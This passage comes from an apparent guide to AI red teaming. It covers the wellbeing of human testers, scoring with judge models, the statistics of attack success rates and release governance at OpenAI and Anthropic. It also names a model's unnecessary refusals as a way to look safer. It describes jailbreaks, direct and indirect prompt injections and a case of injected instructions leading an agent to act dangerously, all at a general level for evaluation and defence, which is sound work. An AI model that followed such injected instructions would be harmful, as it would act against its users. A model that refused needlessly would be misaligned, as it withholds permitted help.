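
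### Skills and how people acquire them

Subject knowledge usually takes years of study or work, so an organiser has to hire people who already have it. A chemist is better able than most crowd workers to tell whether a chatbot's instructions for making a poison would work. Red teamers also pick up some knowledge on the job. One interviewee in the *AURA* study by Zhang and colleagues read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talked, then worked through the material with the rest of the team.

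People learn about a culture mostly by living in it. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea to test chatbots for prejudice against people like themselves. One participant, a private tutor, based a scenario on hearing that local parents wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. An outsider might never have thought of that scenario. Background also matters for scoring. In an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did.

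Skill at probing models comes with practice. Most of the Korean participants failed at first but improved quickly after their first success. General templates helped them start, though they said examples about their own subject would have helped more. The furniture shop could keep an old version of its chatbot for practice, with the two faults that once produced refund promises. A new tester could study a few conversations that triggered those faults, then look for another way to trigger them. Because the faults are known to be there, a beginner would probably get a first success fairly soon.

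### Pay, contracts and careers

There is little evidence on pay. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) spoke to 11 crowd workers who label data, moderate content or red team for AI safety. One reported earning about $12.50 an hour, and four suggested $30 to $50. These are individual accounts rather than results from a wage survey. For comparison, Lin and colleagues put a security professional's rate at $60 an hour.

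The same study included 15 designers of such tasks, one of whom proposed that platforms charge 2–5% more for disturbing work. Even if workers received all of the increase, 5% would raise $12.50 to only about $13.13. Another designer worried that higher pay would draw people into tasks that could hurt them. That could happen, but low pay doesn't relieve the pressure on someone who needs the money. It would be better to pay more and let people keep their pay if they stop.

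Access to support often depends on the worker's contract. Of the 67 people in the *AURA* survey, 52 were full-time employees and 14 were full-time contractors. All 67 said they had access to professional support such as therapy, but one interviewee said that the well-being sessions at work were "not for vendors", meaning outside contractors. Crowd workers are less likely to have such support.

Confidentiality agreements can isolate red teamers further. *When Testing AI Tests Us* notes that these agreements may still allow them to discuss how the work made them feel. It also proposes a professional body that could bargain for recovery time and health insurance, as actors' unions do.

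About 46% of respondents to the *AURA* survey had spent less than two years in their roles and 22% more than five. These figures don't measure how quickly people leave, because they omit everyone who had already quit. An organiser can learn more by recording when and why people leave, with separate records for employees and contractors.

Most *AURA* interviewees saw the work as an entry-level job that might lead to another field, such as design or project management. One had stayed for the chance to move up a tier. A workshop participant said promotion mostly meant managing people. Zhang and colleagues recommend clear career paths and time for professional development at least once a month. A red teamer could also advance from checking transcripts to writing scenarios, training newcomers and drafting the scope. This would reward experience without taking skilled people away from testing.

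### How automation can erode skill

People can lose a skill, or never acquire it, when a machine does the ordinary work. Bainbridge (1983) argued this about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. When an experienced operator changes a setting by hand, the plant's output moves smoothly to the new level, whereas an inexperienced operator makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who mostly watches an automatic system may be out of practice when it fails.

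Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's point that removing the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. It adds that people need time to switch from monitoring a system to controlling it. Operators of a highly automated plant may therefore need more training than their predecessors, even though they intervene less often.

Red teaming could go the same way. Suppose software repeats the furniture shop's old attacks and tries the obvious variations, and a judge model scores the ordinary replies, so employees see only those it can't score reliably. Beginners would then miss the hundreds of routine refusals that would help them recognize a strange one. An expert who is called in only twice a year may have forgotten some methods, and others may no longer work because the chatbot has changed.

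This is an argument by analogy. Bainbridge wrote about plant operators, and the mental skills of red teaming may fade at a different rate from those of manual control. The *AURA* study didn't test whether any red teamer's skill had declined.

An organiser can measure skill loss directly. Every six months, the furniture shop could plant ten known faults in a copy of its chatbot and give each tester two hours to find them without help from software. The faults should change each time but be about equally hard to find. If scores fall over time among testers who mostly review automated results, but not among those who still attack by hand, the shop should give the reviewers more manual work. If both groups do equally well, it doesn't need to pay for that extra work.

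### Harm from playing the attacker

Red teamers may suffer from the harmful content they read and from what they do to provoke it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* calls the work of provoking it "interactional labor". A red teamer imagines a hostile person, acts as that person, records the model's harmful reply and starts again.

The paper bases its argument on other occupations. Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms in daily life. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the learner wasn't real. The stress was weaker when the learner communicated only by text, which suggests that text-based red teaming may be less distressing than work with realistic images or voices.

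The paper also compares red teamers with soldiers who have killed. This comparison is much weaker because, as the paper acknowledges, red teamers don't kill anyone. The paper also notes that the people who attacked Anthropic's models in an early exercise felt positive about the task, so the work can harm red teamers but doesn't always.

Workers' own reports are mixed too. Zhang and colleagues found that success could make red teamers feel worse about themselves, because they had made a model produce something vile. The 67 people surveyed reported average sleep quality between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. Sleep was worse among people with more weekly exposure (correlation 0.36) and among those who worked longer without a break (0.43).

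Those correlations don't prove that exposure harmed anyone's sleep, since people with stressful jobs may differ in other ways. They are also weak evidence about red teamers, because only nine of the 67 did any red teaming, and those nine typically had 1.5 hours of continuous exposure a day, compared with 3.5 hours for the whole group.

### Testing a model for prejudice against oneself

Kim and colleagues measured the effects on red teamers more directly. In South Korea, the derogatory term *jibangdae* refers to universities outside the Seoul area, and employers and even potential partners may look down on their graduates. The researchers advertised for people who had felt hurt or uncomfortable because of this stereotype. Of the 117 who expressed interest, seven showed signs of trauma in a screening questionnaire. The researchers excluded these seven and told them where to find counselling.

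The 20 participants had a 20-minute introduction and then spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express the stereotype. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. They completed questionnaires about their mood and how they saw themselves and their group just before and after the task.

| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
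| Negative emotion | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for one's group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotion | No significant change | – |

Cohen's *d* here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Researchers usually call 0.8 or more a large effect. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because of reactions such as a pounding heart, shame or hopelessness. One participant said the chatbot's insults felt like "the whole world" speaking, because the chatbot had learned from so many people.

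Participants also described benefits in the interviews. They took pride in successful attacks and felt that they were protecting others like them. Some found it comforting when the chatbot refused to insult their group, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. But their questionnaire scores for positive emotion didn't rise, so the evidence of empowerment comes only from the interviews, while there is evidence of distress in both.

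The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from red teaming and how much from spending 45 minutes thinking about discrimination. Participants completed the second questionnaire before a meditation break and a debriefing, so the results don't show how long the distress lasted or whether the break and debriefing helped. No participant later reported sustained distress. The researchers had screened out the people most at risk, so an organiser who skips the screening might see worse reactions.

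### Telling crowd workers what they will see

Crowd workers often learn what a task contains only from a short description, and the person who wrote it may never have thought about the risk to workers. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 people who design such tasks, nine of whom had asked workers to write attacks on AI. Some thought an accurate description was warning enough. Others added keywords such as "toxicity", mentioned "sensitive" material without saying what it was, or explained exactly what workers would see and why it might upset them.

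These choices were largely guesswork. One designer assumed that regular internet use had already hardened workers to harmful content. Another stopped asking for feedback, believing that workers exaggerated their complaints. A third told workers they could leave at any time without harm to themselves, but workers who left would lose their pay.

Several designers feared that detailed warnings would drive workers away, but one noticed that workers gave shorter and vaguer answers when the warning was inadequate. If that pattern holds generally, a good warning could improve the results even if fewer people sign up.

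*Worker Discretion Advised* shows that people can interpret the same warning differently. One task designer took "sensitive" to mean private information, while another thought of the nudity and drug warnings on films. Workers wanted warnings with enough detail to make their own choice. But some didn't know their limits in advance. One worker saw a violent fight in a task and only then realised that they never wanted to see people getting hurt.

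A platform representative suggested telling workers how likely they were to see harmful content, for example one chance in 100. An organiser could estimate this from a small automated trial. A warning might read: "You will try to make a chatbot insult people because of their religion. About one reply in ten will contain an insult. You can stop at any time and keep your full pay."

Neither study tested whether such a warning reduces distress. Qian and colleagues cite research suggesting that warnings can make some people more anxious beforehand, especially those who have experienced trauma. The main reason to give a specific warning is therefore that people have a right to know what they are agreeing to.

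### Whether automation protects people

Automation spares people some exposure to harmful content, but someone still has to check the results, even when software scores them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports that its researchers found stories of murder, abuse and self-harm when they read some of the output from their automated experiment. The paper warns that people who review automated results face exposure similar to that of manual red teamers, though this is based on the researchers' own account and not a measurement.

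Automation can increase one person's exposure to harmful material. Suppose 20 people each hold ten conversations with a chatbot, and 5% of the conversations are harmful. That makes ten harmful conversations, or an average of one for every two people. If software holds 5,000 conversations and the same share are harmful, a single reviewer who reads every harmful one reads 250. At two minutes each, this would take more than eight hours, with no harmless material in between.

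Zhang and colleagues warn in their article on automation that tools which wrongly flag harmless posts could overload moderators and contribute to burnout.

Software may give more relief from the guilt of writing attacks. A red teamer in the *AURA* study liked using prepared prompts because of the reassurance that "I didn't come up with this." To protect people, an organiser can therefore let software write the most hateful attacks and limit how many of the replies each person reads. If each person read at most 25 harmful conversations a day, five people could review all 250 in two days. Mixing in conversations that the judge model passed would help check its scores and also break up the harmful material.

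### Comparing protections

The evidence for these six protections comes mostly from correlations, proposals and workers' opinions. It can help an organiser choose which protections to try, but it can't show how much harm each one prevents.

| Protection | Evidence | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Crowd workers asked Qian and colleagues for specific warnings | A short trial to see what workers will face, and perhaps fewer applicants | People may not know their limits |
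| Graded exposure | Zhang and colleagues propose it for training but report no test | Time to sort material by severity, and slower training | Trainees still reach the worst material |
| Rotation | In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, longer unbroken exposure went with worse sleep | More trained people, or a longer test | More people see some harmful material |
| Blurring | People with longer unbroken exposure rated it more useful (correlation 0.34) | Little, once the software has the feature | It doesn't help with text and can hide context |
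| Counselling | Average usefulness 3.9 out of 5 in the same survey | Professional fees and paid time | Contractors and volunteers may have no access |
| Right to refuse | Crowd workers asked for it; one of the 20 participants in the study by Kim and colleagues stopped early | Pay for unfinished work, and sometimes a replacement | Workers may fear a bad rating |

The right to refuse is a good place to start because it costs little. Suppose 100 crowd workers would each earn $10, and five of them stop halfway. Paying those five in full would cost $50 more than paying them nothing, or 5% of the budget. Paying them for the half they completed would cost only $25 and would discourage people from starting tasks just to abandon them, but each worker who stopped because of distress would lose $5. Full pay is fairer when the material is severe. In either case, the organiser should make sure that stopping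 doesn't lower a worker's rating.

Blurring is less useful for red teaming than for moderation, because red teamers often need to read every word of a reply. Even with images, one person in the *AURA* study viewed them unfiltered to understand the context, while another needed them in black and white. Red teamers should be able to change the filter settings themselves.

Only 48 of the 67 people in the survey had used the professional support available to them, including five of the nine red teamers. One interviewee found group sessions valuable because colleagues described similar experiences. Another thought therapy at work was a waste because the rules forbade talking about problems outside work. An organiser should therefore offer more than one kind of support and schedule it during paid hours.

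*When Testing AI Tests Us* adapts some simple habits from acting. It suggests that red teamers use a separate computer profile for attacks, so that when they log out they can leave behind the hostile character they were playing. It also suggests that they meet afterwards to discuss how the work felt. The paper doesn't report a trial of these habits with red teamers.

Kim and colleagues screened participants, obtained their informed consent, monitored them and paid in full anyone who stopped, but distress still rose sharply during the task. Consent makes the exposure fairer but doesn't prevent distress. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* points out that paid employees can at least ask their employer for help afterwards, whereas volunteers and crowd workers depend on what the organiser chooses to provide. An organiser who can't afford support for people who test a subject such as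 child abuse shouldn't give that subject to volunteers.

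## Scoring the results and judging what they show

A customer tells the furniture shop's chatbot that a table arrived with a cracked leg, and the chatbot replies, "Don't worry, you won't be out of pocket." The reply doesn't mention a refund, but a reasonable customer would probably read it as a commitment to pay, which counts as a failure under the shop's threat model. The shop's scoring method determines whether this failure appears in the results.

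### Rules, judge models and people

The cheapest way to score replies is with a rule. A program could search every reply for phrases such as "we will refund you", but it would miss the cracked table. Researchers who test harmful requests usually search for phrases of refusal instead, and count any reply without one as a successful attack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was asked for fake news. It wrote a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that the story was false. The rule scored this as a successful attack because the model had not refused.

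Judge models can handle wording that nobody listed in advance. Some are classifiers, trained only to sort text into categories of harm, and they tend to miss harms outside those categories. Others are general language models that follow a written scoring prompt, so their scores depend on how well the prompt is written. General models may also refuse to process harmful text, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran the judges it compared on a model without the usual restrictions.

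People are better at understanding context, but they are slow and often disagree, as Anthropic's reviewers did in 2022. People also can't verify claims about subjects they don't know. A programmer can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

Wan and colleagues compared eight automated scorers on the same 1,040 replies from two older models. One researcher had labelled every reply by hand and counted 48 successful attacks, or 4.6%. The table compares the results of four of the scorers with those labels.

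| Scorer | Successes caught (of 48) | False alarms | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that looks for refusals | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI's classifier missed nearly three-quarters of the successful attacks, but it raised enough false alarms that its overall success rate for attacks was fairly close to the human one. Most of the false alarms were refusals, typically of requests about bombs or other weapons, which the classifier seems to have flagged for mentioning the subject. An organiser should therefore compare a judge model's verdicts with human ones reply by reply, because similar totals can hide a lot of disagreement.

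Of the scorers compared, a general language model given explicit criteria and a yes-or-no question agreed best with the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. One person assigned the labels, so Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

A judge model can also be much better at scoring attacks in one subject than in another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated scoring against 600 human labels and found 89% agreement, with few false alarms. But it missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity. If 30% of attacks really worked in each subject, and there were no false alarms, the reported rates would be about 20% for biology and 27% for cybersecurity. Red teamers without specialist knowledge of the subjects supplied the labels, so even the 33% is uncertain.

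### When most flags are wrong

Suppose the furniture shop's software collects 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. The judge model catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, so the judge model's precision is about 15%. Its recall, the share of harmful replies it caught, is 90%. Precision is low because harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces hundreds of false alarms. A team that used the judge model's total number of flags to calculate the failure rate would report 5.85% when the true rate is 1%.

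Accuracy, the share of all replies scored correctly, is a poor measure here. The judge model scores 95% of the replies correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would score 99% correctly.

The shop would raise precision more by reducing false alarms than by reducing misses. If the judge model caught every harmful reply but still flagged 5% of the harmless ones, precision would rise only to 17%. If it still caught 90% of the harmful replies but flagged only 1% of the harmless ones, nearly half of its 189 flags would be right.

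A shop that knows both error rates can correct the total. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then divides by the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate:

(5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%

The correction is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 5.5%, the same calculation would give a true failure rate of about 0.4%. Reading the flagged replies is safer and would take just under ten hours at a minute each.

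Finding the ten missed replies is harder, because they are among the 9,415 that the judge model passed. An employee who read 100 of those at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing one. A sample that small can reveal that a judge model misses many promises, but it can't give a reliable estimate of the miss rate when the model misses few. To estimate recall, the shop should collect replies that people have confirmed as promises, including veiled ones like the reply about the cracked table, and count how many the judge model flags.

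Real tests can produce equally poor precision. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which search software attacked an AI agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. One three-minute run produced 26 alerts, which the paper calls findings. Only five, all of the same type, were real attacks, meaning that the agent read a malicious instruction, immediately took a dangerous action and succeeded.

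More alerts did not mean more real attacks. When the researchers gave the software extra points for signs of a real attack, it produced 18 alerts, none of which was a real attack. Three shorter runs of a simpler version produced seven alerts, three of which were real. One version produced anywhere from 0 to 16 alerts depending only on the random number that started the run, so an organiser who runs such a tool once may learn little about the tool or the target.

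### Judging by hand at DEF CON 2024

The organisers of the 2024 exercise at DEF CON had people judge every report. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a filter called WildGuard. They submitted 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 in total. A report succeeded if it showed that the system behaved differently from how it was documented. The platform logged every message and reply, so participants couldn't submit the failures and hide the rest.

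The panel returned most reports at the first review, usually because they contained only a single example of a known weakness. It wanted evidence of a systematic fault, so participants had to show that their messages were statistically likely to produce bad replies (CSET, 2024). A single bad reply may be a rare accident, but a developer can investigate a message that works in half of its attempts.

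The panel changed its criteria during the event. It first introduced $50 awards for interesting single examples, alongside $500 awards for systematic faults. Participants then began mass-producing jailbreaks, attacks that get round a model's safety limits, so the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer had benefited from the $50 awards and was frustrated by this change, but went on to produce more systematic evidence and earned $2,350 in total. The changes improved the reports, but they also affected how many awards were given, which makes the totals for the two days harder to compare.

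Many decisions required knowledge that a scoring program would have lacked. The judges had to work out whether a chemical formula was dangerous, and whether a request was harmful when the user might have had a good reason for it. They also had to assess material that was taboo in one culture and acceptable in another. Legal experts were available to help when a participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The panel updated the documentation to rule out that use.

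McGregor and colleagues say that the automated scoring tools "proved more confusing than useful". The improvement they most wanted was a way for participants to label the replies themselves. While reading reports, they also discovered that the filter had a more permissive setting than they had intended. Instead of blocking a reply outright, the filter prompted OLMo to try again and refuse. Some of the reported faults therefore came from how the organisers had connected the filter to OLMo. A panel could not find such problems by reading every report if there were 200,000 of them instead of 200.

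### Why success rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, most of them from Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. Two rates are comparable only if both accurately measure the same thing.

Comparisons of attack methods often allow each method a different number of tries. In one published comparison, a new method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the new method had 392 tries at each request and needed only one success, while the older method's score depended on a single reply. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the gap between the two scores can't show which method is better.

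Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by sending an older Meta model 160 supposedly harmful requests, 50 times each, with no attack and a setting that made its replies more random. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% with about the same number of tries, though with a different judge. Researchers who present a sophisticated attack should first show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

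Researchers can also define success more strictly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as a success only if every attempt works, so more attempts lower the success rate. This measure suits a developer who wants to know which attacks work reliably, but not one who fears a single leak of private data and needs to know whether any attempt works.

Even a careful report can leave it unclear whether a failure rate counts prompts or replies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, which produced a harmful reply to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. The testers had sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but Anthropic did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful reply was enough to count a prompt, the rate per reply, which matters more to users because replies are what they receive, could be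 anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%.

Definitions of harm are another problem. Of the 76 research papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment used "harmful" requests from the earlier study, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. The earlier study's category for political activity had ten requests, all supposedly against OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one, and that seven were borderline and two harmless. A model that answers such requests will get a high attack success rate even though its answers are useful. The wording of the attackers' instructions can also change the results, as the experiment with 45 versions showed.

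Even with the same requests and the same number of tries, a judge model can make two equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each system succeed and the judge model classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. The measured success rates could still be 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge model flags 76% of the harmful replies and 16% of the harmless ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge model's errors separately for every system and attack method.

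Wan and colleagues found that the choice of classifier changed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. Human labels showed little difference between the models, but OpenAI's classifier rated the newer one as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), while the HarmBench classifier rated it as less vulnerable (1.9% against 4.4%). The statistical evidence for the second difference was weaker. The success rate also depended on the passing score. When a judge model rated replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

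An attack success rate also doesn't predict how often ordinary users will see harm. To estimate that, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had its GPT‑5.6 Sol model write a new final reply to each. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy. This forecast is useful for planning customer support but is of little use for estimating what a determined attacker could do.

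### Small failure rates and repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker good odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

OpenAI reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections, which a user types into the chat to override the system's standing instructions. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of including at least one successful attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a failure rate of about 3.8% for a stronger set of prompt injections, which would give 100 independent attempts about a 98% chance of including at least one successful attack.

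Attempts are often not independent, and treating them as if they were can make the estimate too high or too low. An average success rate of 0.05% could mean that every attack works once in 2,000 tries, or that one attack in 100 works 5% of the time and the other 99 never work. In the second case, someone who picks one attack at random and repeats it 1,000 times has only about a 1% chance of success, because that attack probably never works. Someone who sends 1,000 different attacks once each has about a 39% chance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by giving each harmful request its own probability of success.

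An attacker who learns from each reply may do better than the formula predicts, since later attempts are more likely to work. An attacker would do worse against a system that blocks an account after ten suspicious messages. The formula is most useful for checking whether a rate that looks small is small enough for the number of attempts the system will face.

Repeated attempts also magnify the effect of the judge model's mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 as a success, the chance of at least one false success in 1,000 harmless replies is 63%. A test that counts a scenario as broken after any success will therefore record many false breaks. OpenAI notes that its jailbreak test becomes harder to score reliably as the attacker gets more tries, because the judge model must also be robust to every attempt.

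A system that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Suppose the furniture shop repairs its chatbot and then sees no promised refunds in 200 new test conversations. The true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. With 2,000 customer conversations a month, that would be up to 30 promised refunds a month, if real customers behave like the testers.

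Kaur applies this to a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. No failures in 520 tests gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. That is good evidence against a rate of 1% but poor evidence against a rate of one in 1,000, because a model with that rate would pass all 520 tests 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 tests. For very rare but catastrophic harms, Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for bigger tests and rely on other evidence.

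The rule of three also assumes that tests are independent. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, they count as one test. Separate conversations by the same tester will probably resemble one another too. Suppose 20 testers hold ten conversations each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between conversations by the same tester. Kaur's method divides the 200 conversations by 1.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 105 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1.5% to nearly 3%. This adjustment is approximate, but it moves the limit in the right direction.

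A clean result also means little if the testers would have missed the fault anyway. Kaur recommends trying the same procedure on a model known to have the fault. The shop could give its testers the old chatbot, with its two refund faults, without telling them which version it is. If they usually find a fault in the old version and find nothing in the new one, the repair probably worked. The procedure should also seldom report faults in a sound chatbot, because a procedure that nearly always reports faults can't distinguish good chatbots from bad ones.

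### When a developer trains on the test

If the chatbot's supplier trains it on the twelve conversations that produced refund promises, the chatbot will probably pass all twelve. It may have learned not to promise refunds, or it may have learned only to recognise those conversations. Repeating them is still a good way to catch an old fault that comes back, but a perfect score is now weak evidence of how the chatbot will respond to other customers.

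A developer has to hold some attacks out of training to tell whether a model has learned to resist new attacks or only recognizes those it has seen. OpenAI did this with GPT‑5.6, training it on the weaker half of a set of GPT‑Red's attacks and testing it on the stronger half. It also held out one set of tasks from each broad area, such as web search, and excluded from training all prompt injections in one area, software work by AI agents.

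| Test of GPT‑5.6 | How new the attacks were | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known prompt injections in connected services such as email | Familiar | Resisted nearly all; GPT‑5.1 resisted 64.9% |
| Known prompt injections in search results and other tools | Familiar, but stronger | Sol resisted 91.0%; GPT‑5.1 resisted 42.3% |
| Direct prompt injections that use fake reasoning | A type that an early GPT‑Red had found | Resisted 95.9%; GPT‑5.1 resisted 5.2% |
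| Stronger attacks, sets of tasks and an area held out of training | New to the model | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| New attacks by GPT‑Red in a copy of the human contest | Familiar attacker, held-out scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the contest | Human, but written before GPT‑5.6 existed | Resisted 100%, after correction of one scoring mistake |

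The improvement is large and extends beyond the attacks used in training. But the held-out attacks succeeded much more often than the 0.05% in OpenAI's announcement, and nearly half worked in the hardest of those tests. Part of the gap comes from selection. OpenAI chose some of the held-out attacks because they often succeeded against another model, whereas the 0.05% is an average over all of GPT‑Red's attempts, presumably including many poor ones.

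The figures also use different units: GPT‑Red's 84% against GPT‑5.1, from the earlier comparison with people, is a share of scenarios, while the figure of under 4% for GPT‑5.6 is a share of attempts. An attacker that succeeds once in 100 attempts at a scenario has broken it, even though its success rate per attempt is 1%, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure progress.

The perfect score on human attacks is encouraging because GPT‑5.6 was trained on attacks generated by software. However, OpenAI replayed old attacks, which their writers had adjusted to the replies of earlier models but could not adjust to those of GPT‑5.6. Replayed attacks often fail anyway, as Dziemian and colleagues found. A new contest against GPT‑5.6 would be a much stronger test.

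The training also seems to have helped mainly against the kind of attack it covered. In a separate test of jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT‑5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT‑5.5. A model can look safer by refusing more, so OpenAI also checked for unnecessary refusals and reports that normal abilities did not suffer. These tests mostly covered the model without the extra protections around OpenAI's products, and those protections should make real attacks harder.

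### A checklist for reading a red-teaming report

Published reports often leave out basic numbers. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests. Readers can use the table below to decide how much weight a result deserves, and can ask the organiser for anything missing.

| What to check | What a useful report contains | Warning sign |
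|---|---|---|
| Target | The version tested, its settings and its filters | The report names a product but no version |
| Scope | The harms and languages tested, the attackers' instructions and what the team left out | A narrow test supports a broad claim of safety |
| Attackers | Their skills, access, time and number of tries | The report compares people with software but omits their budgets |
| Definition of success | A written definition, with examples of borderline replies | Any reply that isn't a refusal counts as a success |
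| Unit | The number of failures and the number of replies, attempts or scenarios | A percentage appears without saying what it is a percentage of |
| Comparisons | The same requests, tries and scoring for both systems | One system had one try per request and the other had hundreds |
| Judge model | Its version, scoring prompt and passing score, with its misses and false alarms for each system and subject | The report gives only overall accuracy |
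| Human checks | How many flagged and passed replies people read, and whether they saw the software's score first | "Human-reviewed" appears without a number |
| Findings | Distinct failures that someone has checked and reproduced | The headline figure is a count of alerts |
| Clean results | The highest failure rate that the test could have missed | "No failures found" becomes "safe" |
| Sensitivity | A trial of the same procedure on a system with known faults | Nobody knows whether the testers could have found the fault |
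| Training | Separate results for attacks held out of training | The best score comes from attacks used to train the model |
| Ordinary use | A check that the system still answers harmless requests | Failures fell, but nobody counted refusals |

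## Deciding who controls release, outside testing and legal duties

A red-teaming report can satisfy every row of that checklist and still lead to no change. If testers find that the furniture shop's repaired chatbot promises refunds again, someone must have the authority to keep the new version off the website, and that person probably shouldn't be the manager who told the owner it would launch on Monday.

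### Who can delay a release

The shop should settle this in writing before testing starts. Findings could go to the manager and the owner at the same time, so that neither can withhold them, and the owner could have the power to delay release. The same page should list the changes that require a new test. A reworded instruction or a new filter needs the usual retest. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the old results are very little guide to the new one, and the shop has to start testing again.

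Large developers divide these powers among more people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs before release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. According to *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI made this committee independent in 2024, with Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. Quartz reported that the committee and the full board can delay a release until OpenAI resolves their safety concerns.

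In this arrangement, red teamers give evidence to a group that advises the decision-makers. Each step can weaken a finding, for instance if a summary changes "we broke it every time" to "some risk remains". An easy precaution is to send the testers' own account to the board committee unedited.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. OpenAI must also document why it considers the risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning wrong. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and the framework says only that the company "may" consult outside experts.

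Anthropic's policy gives the company's senior executives, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to veto big advances in capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

Formal authority also depends on people's willingness to use it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and argued that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes Robinson's view that the problem goes deeper than specific rules or laws and lies in the companies' culture. This is the judgement of one former employee, though one whose job was to turn test results into public documents. An organiser can look for harder evidence by asking when a finding last delayed a release, and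 for how long. If no finding ever has, either every product was ready on time or nobody was willing to use their authority.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

The system card for GPT-5.6, dated 9 July 2026, describes one of the largest testing programmes any developer has made public. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours for automated attacks, measured in hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, which is about 80 years of running time for a single chip.

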